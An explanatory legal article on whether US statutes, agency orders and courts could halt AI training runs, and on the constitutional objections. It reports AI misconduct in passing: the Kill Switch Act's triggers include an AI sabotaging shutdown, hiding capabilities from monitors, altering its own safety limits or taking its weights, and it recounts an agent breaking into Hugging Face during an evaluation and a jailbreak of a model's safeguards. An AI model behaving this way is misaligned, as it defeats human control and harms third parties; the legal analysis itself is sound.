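# Legal and constitutional objections to government orders halting AI training runs

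## What a halt order is and which legal questions it raises

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop training an artificial intelligence model after training has begun. United States law does not settle who, if anyone, may issue one. Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology, as Swenson noted in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). People who want a halt have sought a new power for a federal agency, a pause imposed directly by statute, or a court injunction. Companies could challenge any of these by disputing the legal authority behind it or invoking their constitutional rights.

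### What exists halfway through a training run

A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that sets a model's weights, the numbers that, with its code, determine its output. The weights start close to random. Software feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats with the next batch. Developers usually add a later stage in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a computer program, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely.

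If a training run stops halfway, the company still has a set of partly trained weights. Engineers save copies at intervals, mainly so that a hardware fault doesn't wipe out weeks of work, and each copy is a working but unfinished model that the company can test and later continue training. So a halt need not destroy anything. It does delay the run, and when companies are racing each other, the delay may take away much of the run's value. The company also keeps paying for the many chips it reserved, though it can often move them to other work. No customer has used the unreleased model, so evidence of danger has to come mostly from the company's own tests, the behaviour of earlier models, or forecasts.

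A government can refuse a licence before a training run begins, when the applicant has a plan and perhaps a data centre, or it can block the release of a finished model, whose abilities testers can measure. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took the second approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit models for government testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, also concerned access to existing models.

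A halt order takes effect during training, when the company has already spent much of the money but nobody fully knows what the model will be able to do. Most legal writing on the control of AI concerns licensing, release or access, and its arguments apply to a halt only by analogy. Comparisons with either licensing or release can mislead, because a company halfway through a run has more to lose than a licence applicant, and the government has less evidence to show a judge than a regulator who can examine a finished model.

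### An agency order: the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that comes close to creating such a power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, order a company to shut down an AI system.

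The bill has two money thresholds. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a technology, makes it available to third parties, and (with its affiliates) took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of the following:

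- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

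None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing".

After an incident, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of it. The listed actions are stopping inference (running a model to produce answers), terminating user access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the technology down. The company must preserve the weights, and the order stays in force while the company asks for reconsideration. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

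These rules might not reach an unreleased model that is still in training. If a company has used $70 million of computing six weeks into a run, the model is below the $100 million line and is not yet a covered technology. It may cross the line a few weeks later, but a lawyer could still argue that the company has not "developed" a model it is still training.

The definition of a covered entity is harder to apply. Each of its three conditions refers back to "such technology". If those words mean the particular model, no model in training can meet them, because it has no customers and earned nothing last year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes roughly this view, describing covered systems as those offered to third parties. Oddly, this reading would exempt every new flagship model until the calendar year after it had earned its first $500 million.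 It seems at least as good a reading that the words mean a company's large AI systems as a class. A firm with a big commercial chatbot would then already be a covered entity, and its unreleased model would be another covered technology.

The trigger is a more serious obstacle because the incident must already have happened, so a forecast that the finished model will be dangerous is not enough. The testing exclusion rules out much of what could go wrong before release, but perhaps not all of it. Training is not obviously "testing", and a model that interfered with a shutdown instruction during the task stage of a run might well fall under the bill.

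A breach in July 2026 shows how awkward the line is. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the incident happened during an internal evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the agent used an unreleased model. The exclusion arguably covers the breach, but one could also argue that the testing ended when the agent left its controlled environment and entered someone else's servers. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which may explain why the wording fits the case so badly.

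Three of the four remedies the bill lists concern a model in use, and only "shut down" resembles a halt to training. The bill also calls the scheme a "deployment-corrections framework". But the list is not exhaustive, because an order "may include" those actions, and a Secretary could argue that stopping a run is proportionate to a grave enough incident. Even on the broadest reading, the department could stop a run only at a company that already sells a large AI system, and only after a qualifying incident outside testing. The bill would have to be reworded to grant a general power to stop training.

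The department could supply some of them. It would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and it could use those updates to cover unreleased models. The bill doesn't give it the same power over the definition of "covered incident", so the exclusion for testing would remain.

In late November 2026 the bill, now H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee. The thresholds, penalties and testing exclusion reported by Broadband Breakfast match the July draft. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress meets in January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it.

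### A pause by statute: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Congress could also make continued training unlawful for everyone by statute, without an agency order. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill that would do this on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing and deploying "artificial superintelligence" and a temporary pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has set rules and a process for reviewing models.

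The pause is the part that would stop a training run. It would apply as soon as the law took effect, so no official would have to single out a company or wait for an incident. It is unclear how many runs it would stop, because the sponsors' summary has no cost or computing threshold for "advanced" AI and no separate provision for runs already under way. Casar has said that the pause would not cover all AI systems. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), which would be closer to a licensing system than a halt.

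The permanent ban applies to a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and to one capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Including systems that only match human performance sets a lower threshold than press accounts of the bill suggest. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the first part of the definition as a system that "exceeds" human ability. The test is also hard to apply during a training run, when the company is still finding out what the model can do. If the company guesses wrong, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, whereas the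 Kill Switch Act would have a company preserve the model's weights.

The sponsors defend the pause partly by citing the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind. That may be a good political argument, but it does not answer a constitutional objection, because a company can promise to do what the government has no power to compel. In September Cappelletti said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won the midterm elections, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for greater oversight, could veto it.

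### An injunction: the nonprofits' suit

The remaining route is a lawsuit, which needs no new law if the plaintiffs are right about existing law. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) described the suit as an attempt to freeze frontier AI development. A court is part of the government, so an injunction would be a halt order in the full sense even though private groups asked for it.

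The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. (In September the Alliance's chief executive had declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar ban, saying he preferred "a more measured approach".) They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: recursive self-improvement of AI systems, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the conduct a public nuisance. To show that the conduct harmed them, they say they had to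 divert resources from other work.

*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes the court order the nonprofits want. It would forbid the companies to develop or deploy systems more capable than their most advanced ones as of 12 November 2026, and would forbid AI systems to direct research into more capable AI on their own. The order would cover most frontier runs in progress, because companies start such runs to produce a model more capable than their last. The parties would also dispute what the baseline is and how anyone can tell mid-run that the result will exceed it. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety failures persuasive but the case for this injunction much weaker, because showing that a technology is risky does not establish that a court may suspend its development. No court had ruled on the claims when the first reports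 appeared.

State governments are trying the same route. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June, asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and was still waiting for a ruling on that motion in mid-November. After Florida filed the motion, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards in place. Such a pause raises none of the constitutional questions, because no one ordered it. Companies that slow down together run a different risk. Another lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny mentions, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down.

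### What a court would ask

A court reviewing an agency's halt order asks first whether a statute authorizes it, and only then whether the Constitution forbids it. An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and American judges prefer not to decide a constitutional question when a narrower ground will settle the case. If no statute authorizes the order, the judge can strike it down without ruling on speech or property rights. The Sanders and Casar bill would largely remove the first question because Congress itself would impose the pause, so the companies would have to rely on constitutional objections. In the nonprofits' suit, the first question is whether a California statute about business practices lets a judge halt a line of research.

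A free speech challenge depends largely on how closely the court examines the government's reasons. Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and it usually applies when a law singles out speech for its content. In 2015, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down a rule in Gilbert, Arizona, that let residents keep political signs up for months but allowed signs giving directions to a church service for only a few hours. Intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to meet, applies to laws that burden speech without targeting its content. The government needs an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. Under this test, the Court in 1989 upheld a New York City rule that required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician to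 keep the noise down.

Governments lose far more often under the strict test, so companies argue that it applies. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* describes Meta's challenge to a California law on social media access, which Meta called a content-based restriction on its editorial activity. A developer resisting a halt would first have to show that training a model counts as expression, or that stopping it burdens expression, because otherwise neither test applies. If a judge regards a training run as conduct, like running a chemical plant, the government needs little more than a rational reason.

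A company that received a halt order could raise four objections. It could argue that no existing statute gives any official the power to stop a training run. Even if a statute authorized the order, the company could argue that it violates the First Amendment by blocking expression before it occurs (a prior restraint). If the order came without notice and a fair hearing, the company could argue that it was deprived of liberty or property without due process. Finally, it could argue that the government took its property by leaving it with unfinished weights and idle machines, and that the Fifth Amendment requires compensation.

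## Whether existing emergency powers reach a training run

No federal statute mentions halting a training run, so an official who wanted to stop one would have to find the power in a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the candidates for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, and ranked them by relevance. They put the Defense Production Act (DPA) first and export controls second, followed by emergency powers over foreign commerce and communications equipment, then conditions on federal funding and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission. They concluded, in short, that the government could not track and license advanced AI under existing law. Their ranking is still a sensible place to start, but ordering a halt is different from requiring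 a licence, and since 2024 the government has threatened an AI company with one of these powers and used another.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry toward military needs. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII of the original seven in 1953. It let the others expire, including Title II, which had allowed the government to requisition property.

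Title I lets the government give orders. Under its priority power, an agency can attach a rating to a contract, and the supplier must then fill that contract before any unrated one. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as routine in defense purchasing, including software purchases. The allocation power goes much further, letting the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary to promote the national defense. Officials used it during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. An executive order divides these powers among six agencies. Computing falls to the Commerce Department, which handles everything except food, energy, health, transport and water.

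Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government offer companies subsidies, loans and purchase commitments. The Defense Department used it in April 2020 to spend $133 million on expanding N95 mask production. An agency could write a pause clause into a Title III contract, but a company could avoid the clause by declining the money.

Title VII lets the government demand information, by subpoena if necessary. An official could use this power to learn that a run was under way and what the company's tests had found, but not to stop the run. Title VII also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies, and it gives those companies a defense against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreements. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use such an agreement to pause, or to limit how fast their training runs grow.

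Most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. A provision in a stopgap spending law postponed the expiry from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Government funding also runs out on 11 December, and Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* on 30 November that lawmakers had not yet passed another extension. The DPA Modernization Act, a bill described by the Congressional Research Service (2026), would extend the DPA by five years.

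The Act last lapsed in October and November 2025, and the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* advised that agencies could not issue new rated contracts until Congress acted. A lapse would also prevent new halt orders under Title I. The section on voluntary agreements would stay in force, because it is one of four that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as exempt from the expiry date.

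### Whether allocating computing power could stop a run

The best argument for a halt under the DPA relies on the allocation power. A training run uses chips, a data center and often a cloud contract, which the Act covers as materials, facilities and services. The president may allocate all of these "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks the national defense requires. Congress has widened "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Under guidance from the federal committee that coordinates these powers, agencies may use them against cyberattacks, terrorism, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. If officials believed that a half-trained model would soon help people attack power grids, they could stop the run by assigning its computing power to another use.

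Bullock and colleagues outline two ways the Commerce Department could use emergency powers. It could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements, or it could order companies that don't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models. They had licensing in mind, but either order would also work during a training run.

The idea has some basis in regulation and precedent. The Commerce Department's DPA regulations provide for a type of allocation order, called a directive, that can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item or prohibit it from using certain facilities. The Act's allocation wording closely follows a wartime statute under which the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close in 1942. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power in April 2020 to stop companies exporting masks and gloves without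 its approval, contrary to Bullock and colleagues' statement that no administration had used it since the Cold War.

But each of those restrictions secured a supply of something. The Board closed the gold mines to free miners and machinery for copper and other metals that the war effort needed, and the agency kept masks in the country because hospitals were running out. If the government halts a training run because the finished model would be dangerous, it isn't trying to free the chips for another use. The same regulations reserve allocation for cases where supply is too short to meet defense needs through priority ratings. They also provide that no company should have to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market, which would count against an order aimed at a single AI developer. The department could rewrite its regulations, or the president could act directly under the statute,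 but the order would still be hard to reconcile with the statute's purpose.

The Act also bars the president from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. An order stopping one run probably falls outside this limit, since it does not control how chips are distributed generally. The government could also argue that the limit covers only materials, not services such as cloud contracts or facilities such as data centers. A rule that stopped every large run in the country would be harder to defend.

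Companies could also point to the lapse of Title II, which let the government requisition property for defense. Because Congress allowed that power to expire, a judge might hesitate to find a substitute for it in the word "allocate". The government could answer that it isn't requisitioning anything, because the company keeps its machines and can use them for any other work. That answer is fairly good for a short halt but gets weaker the longer the machines have no profitable alternative use.

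An order that moved particular chips to particular defense work would therefore have a reasonable chance in court. But most advocates of a halt want an order whose only purpose is to stop the run, and the legal case for that would be much weaker.

### How two administrations have used the Act on AI

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the information power. It told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs, their security for model weights and the results of adversarial testing. Republican officials and some industry groups questioned its legality, arguing that the DPA concerns production, "not restriction", and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments dubious. They pointed out that the information power requires no emergency, and that safety testing is as much a part of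 manufacturing as machining a component. The open-ended duty to keep reporting troubled them more, since earlier surveys under this power had covered an industry at a single point in time. No court settled the matter before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The reply to the production argument works for a reporting duty but less well for a halt, because a company can test a model and still finish it, while a halt stops the training.

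The Trump administration then threatened to use Title I. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. (After the company held out, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court.)

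Rozenshtein argues that the legality of such an order depends on whether the government is asking for a product the company already makes. If the Pentagon wants Claude as it is but without the contractual restrictions, it can say it is only changing the terms of sale, and the broad allocation wording supports that argument. Anthropic can reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells unrestricted Claude to nobody. If the Pentagon wants Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, the result looks much more like a new product. The Act does not clearly let the government demand one, and by default the regulations allow a company to refuse a rated order for something it does not supply. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

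A halt fits neither category, because the government would not be asking for a product. An agency could still use the priority power to stop a run indirectly, by placing rated orders for so much computing that a company had none left for training. This would work best against a company such as Google, which sells cloud computing to customers and could hardly claim that it does not supply it. The government would, however, have to pay for the capacity and show a defense use for it.

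A company that received a DPA order would probably obey under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, since willful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but few executives would risk prison.

### The June 2026 export directive

Export controls rank higher among these powers than they did in 2024. Bullock and colleagues wrote that officials had used them mostly on hardware, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to take two of the most capable AI models out of service within a day.

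The department did this with an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that a particular export needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a regulation. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about selling certain chips to China and Russia. According to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the June letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before sharing Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 with any foreign national anywhere in the world. The letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, the part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that covers interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies.

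American customers also lost access, though the order did not mention them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) explains. The government gave no detailed public reason. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and called the response disproportionate. The department later revoked the letter, and access returned on 1 July, according to Everhem's *The Anatomy of Algorithmic Export Control Revocation*.

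It is doubtful whether all of this was lawful. Section 4817 covers technologies that several agencies have jointly identified as essential to national security, through a process that includes public notice and comment. A challenger could argue that a letter about two products from one company skips that process. The government would point out that the section expressly allows it to impose interim controls, including by informing a person that an export needs a licence.

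A bigger dispute is whether export controls cover remote access. When someone in Toronto uses Claude, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. Since 2009, Commerce Department guidance has treated selling computing over the internet as a service, not an export of the software involved. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to extend the export statute to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the statute already covered it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5* nonetheless warned clients that they might need controls on requests that software sends to a restricted model. It also warned them about "deemed exports", which occur when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

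Legion LegalTech, a California company whose legal software ran on Anthropic's models, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, whom the directive covered. Legion asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary order against enforcement. The models were available again eight days later, which probably made both requests moot.

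Legion would have struggled on statutory grounds anyway. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from judicial review under that act. A challenger can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington made the second argument hard to win when it refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese textile company.

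Such a letter about an unreleased model could shut foreign engineers out of its training run overnight. If they included the people who knew how to keep the run going, the company might have to stop it until it had reorganised the team or obtained licences for them. The June directive already covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The remote-access dispute would matter less here, because engineers on a run often handle the weights and source code themselves, and giving foreign engineers that access is much closer to an ordinary deemed export.

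But the run itself would remain legal. The export statute covers shipments out of the country, releases to foreign nationals and transfers within foreign countries, so American employees could go on training the model in an American data center. A company that trained partly in data centers abroad would be more exposed, since it has to send weights across the border. The department also has rules against Americans "supporting" foreign weapons programs, and it can send "is informed" letters under those too. Applying them to the training of a general-purpose model that no weapons program has used would be hard to justify.

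### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act and other statutes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or prohibit transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat behind the emergency must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the president can act only on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An American company training its own model on its own chips in Texas does not obviously meet either condition. A foreign shareholder has an interest in the company's shares, but not necessarily in its chips.

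IEEPA would work better against a foreign company that rented American cloud computing for a training run. Biden's 2023 order used it as the basis for a plan to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those training powerful models. Bullock and colleagues noted that this plan drew much less criticism than the reporting duty under the DPA. A president who can demand a report on such a transaction can probably also prohibit it.

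Even where a foreign interest exists, IEEPA exempts "informational materials" and personal communications. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied partly on those exemptions when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Whether model weights count as informational materials is unsettled. The question matters more for an order against sending weights abroad than for a halt, which stops a computation but doesn't restrict existing information.

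The Supreme Court has since read the statute more narrowly, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The decision doesn't rule out a halt where a foreign interest exists, because IEEPA never mentions tariffs but expressly lets the president "prohibit" the use of foreign-owned property. However, the decision makes it riskier for a president to use broad emergency wording in a way no predecessor has.

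Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 may be more promising, because it lets the president shut down some equipment in a national emergency. The equipment must be able to emit radio waves in a certain range and be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Many modern computers meet this description, but Bullock and colleagues point out that servers connected by optical fiber may not. They thought the government was unlikely to try using the section to shut down computers.

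The Federal Trade Commission has come closest to making companies destroy models. In several settlements, companies agreed to delete models built with illegally collected data. A similar case could reach a model in training if its data were also illegally collected. But the Commission would need a violation of consumer protection law, and training a dangerous model might not violate that law just because the model is dangerous.

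### Acting without a clear statute

A president might decide that none of these laws fits and order a halt anyway, relying on the Constitution's grant of executive power. The leading case against this is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). With a steel strike hours away during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. The DPA still had a title allowing the government to requisition property at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met the title's conditions and complained that the procedure was too slow.

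Courts now use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the steel case. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Where Congress has been silent, the outcome depends on the circumstances. Congress had considered giving presidents a seizure power in 1947 and decided against it, so Jackson placed Truman's seizure of the steel mills in the weakest category.

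An AI halt would probably start in the middle category, because Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it. The government could argue that a halt is milder than Truman's seizure, since officials would not take over the company or run its machines. It could also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran without an explicit statute. But that case arose from a hostage crisis with a foreign government, and Congress had long accepted presidential settlements of such claims. Congress has no comparable record of letting presidents shut down domestic research.

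An agency that relied on a statute would face the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using a rarely invoked section of the Clean Air Act to push power companies away from coal. A halt order based on the DPA would have the same weakness, because it would draw a new power over a large industry from old, general language. A court seems unlikely to accept the government's possible argument that a single order against a single run is not a major question, because the government would be claiming a power to stop any run at any company.

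The DPA gives the government a better reply than the EPA had. Rozenshtein points out that Congress wrote the Act to let presidents direct the economy, although he thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. The tariff ruling also leaves uncertain how far the doctrine applies to emergency powers, because only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

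Companies would also argue that members of Congress would not have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act if the executive already had the power to order a shutdown. Judges usually give little weight to bills that have not passed. But in the EPA case, the majority counted against the agency the fact that Congress had repeatedly considered similar programs and declined to enact them.

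## Whether a halt would violate freedom of speech

If Congress did authorize a halt, a company would probably argue next that the order violates the First Amendment. No court has decided whether training a model is speech, and the Supreme Court has never settled the matter even for ordinary software. The objection has four premises:

1. Training a model is protected expression, or a necessary step towards it.
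2. A halt restricts that expression rather than some unprotected conduct.
3. A halt is a prior restraint, because it comes before the company can publish anything.
4. The government cannot justify the restriction.

A company could win without proving a prior restraint, since an ordinary restriction on speech can also fail strict scrutiny.

### Whether training is expression

In Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* (2023), John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution imagined something close to a halt, a government ban on training or using AI models above a certain size. Supporters would argue that the ban restricted computation and affected artists and writers only incidentally. Villasenor described the counterargument that people use generative models largely to produce writing, images and music, so a cap on computing would mostly limit expression.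 He contrasted this with the software in a driverless car, which is used for steering rather than expression.

In *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, Rinehart (2024) complains that people calling for a six-month pause had barely discussed its legal basis. He also quotes Villasenor, who sees "a good (though untested) argument" that a company may train a model on data it obtained lawfully. The argument is untested because the nearest cases concern code that people had written and wanted to publish.

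The best-known case is *Bernstein*. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that source code (the form programmers write and read) was expressive as cryptographers used it. Rinehart calls this case the benchmark, but the court later withdrew the opinion. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order forbidding a hackers' magazine to post a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny because the order concerned what the program did rather than any ideas its code conveyed to readers. An AI company that relied on *Corley* might therefore establish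 that it was speaking and still lose.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit made it harder for challengers to show that the First Amendment covers their code. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey makes it a crime to distribute them to residents who aren't licensed manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a panel that upheld the dismissal of the company's suit. She accepted that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say that a challenger in the Third Circuit must now plead facts about five things: the code's technical nature, its use, the people involved, its purpose and its message. They argue that this conflicts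 with *Junger*, where the judges considered what code does only after deciding that the First Amendment covered it. A federal judge in Florida adopted the five-part test two weeks after the ruling.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict, in petition No. 26-184. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on 24 September. Edwards (2026) points out in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that such a request takes only one justice. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and the Supreme Court's docket showed no decision at the start of December (*Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026).

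Even a win for Defense Distributed might not help an AI company much, because a halt stops the company from producing more weights but leaves its engineers free to publish their source code. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which instruct a machine and which no human can read. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say the *Bernstein* panel refused to protect object code, though the panel left that question open. If they are right about weights, the company loses most of its free speech argument.

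Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes nearly the opposite view. Paradis treats algorithms as instructions, which the government may regulate fairly freely, but treats a language model's weights as an encoding of the speech in its training data. People choose that data, and their choice affects the model's answers. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court described compiling other people's speech as expressive activity. Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by comparing them to the etchings on a CD, which nobody can read either.

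The CD comparison is weak because a model, unlike a CD player, produces sentences that nobody wrote. The argument from editorial choice is better. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, adds that developers keep making such choices after selecting the data, when they set training objectives and adjust the model's behavior. A halt could stop a company before it had carried out those choices.

Barthold's main argument, though, is that listeners have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that the government can't avoid this right by restricting the supplier. He infers this from a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. He is writing about a model's outputs, so his argument applies to a halt only by analogy. The analogy is loose, because the propaganda already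 existed and was addressed to someone, while a halt prevents a new source from being created and leaves the public with every model already on sale.

Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's outputs are no one's protected speech. The developer hasn't thought of most of what the model will produce and would reject much of it, so the outputs are no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are its parents'. They aren't the user's speech either, because the user asked for something new. The model itself has no constitutional rights. Corporations do have speech rights, but these derive from the rights of their people.

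But Salib accepts that people have First Amendment interests in listening to a model and in using it as a tool for their own speech. Courts review laws that burden listening or tools less strictly than laws that restrict speech directly. So even under Salib's skeptical account, a company could still raise a First Amendment objection, at least for a language model. The outcome would then depend largely on why the government stopped the run.

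### Whether a halt targets speech or conduct

In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment did not stop New York officials from closing an adult bookstore where prostitution occurred. The owners sold books, which are protected, but the officials were acting against the prostitution. The Court applied no First Amendment test and noted that the owners could sell the same books elsewhere.

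A government lawyer would likewise argue that if a half-trained model broke into another company's servers, an order to stop the run would be a response to the break-in and would leave the developer free to publish whatever it liked.

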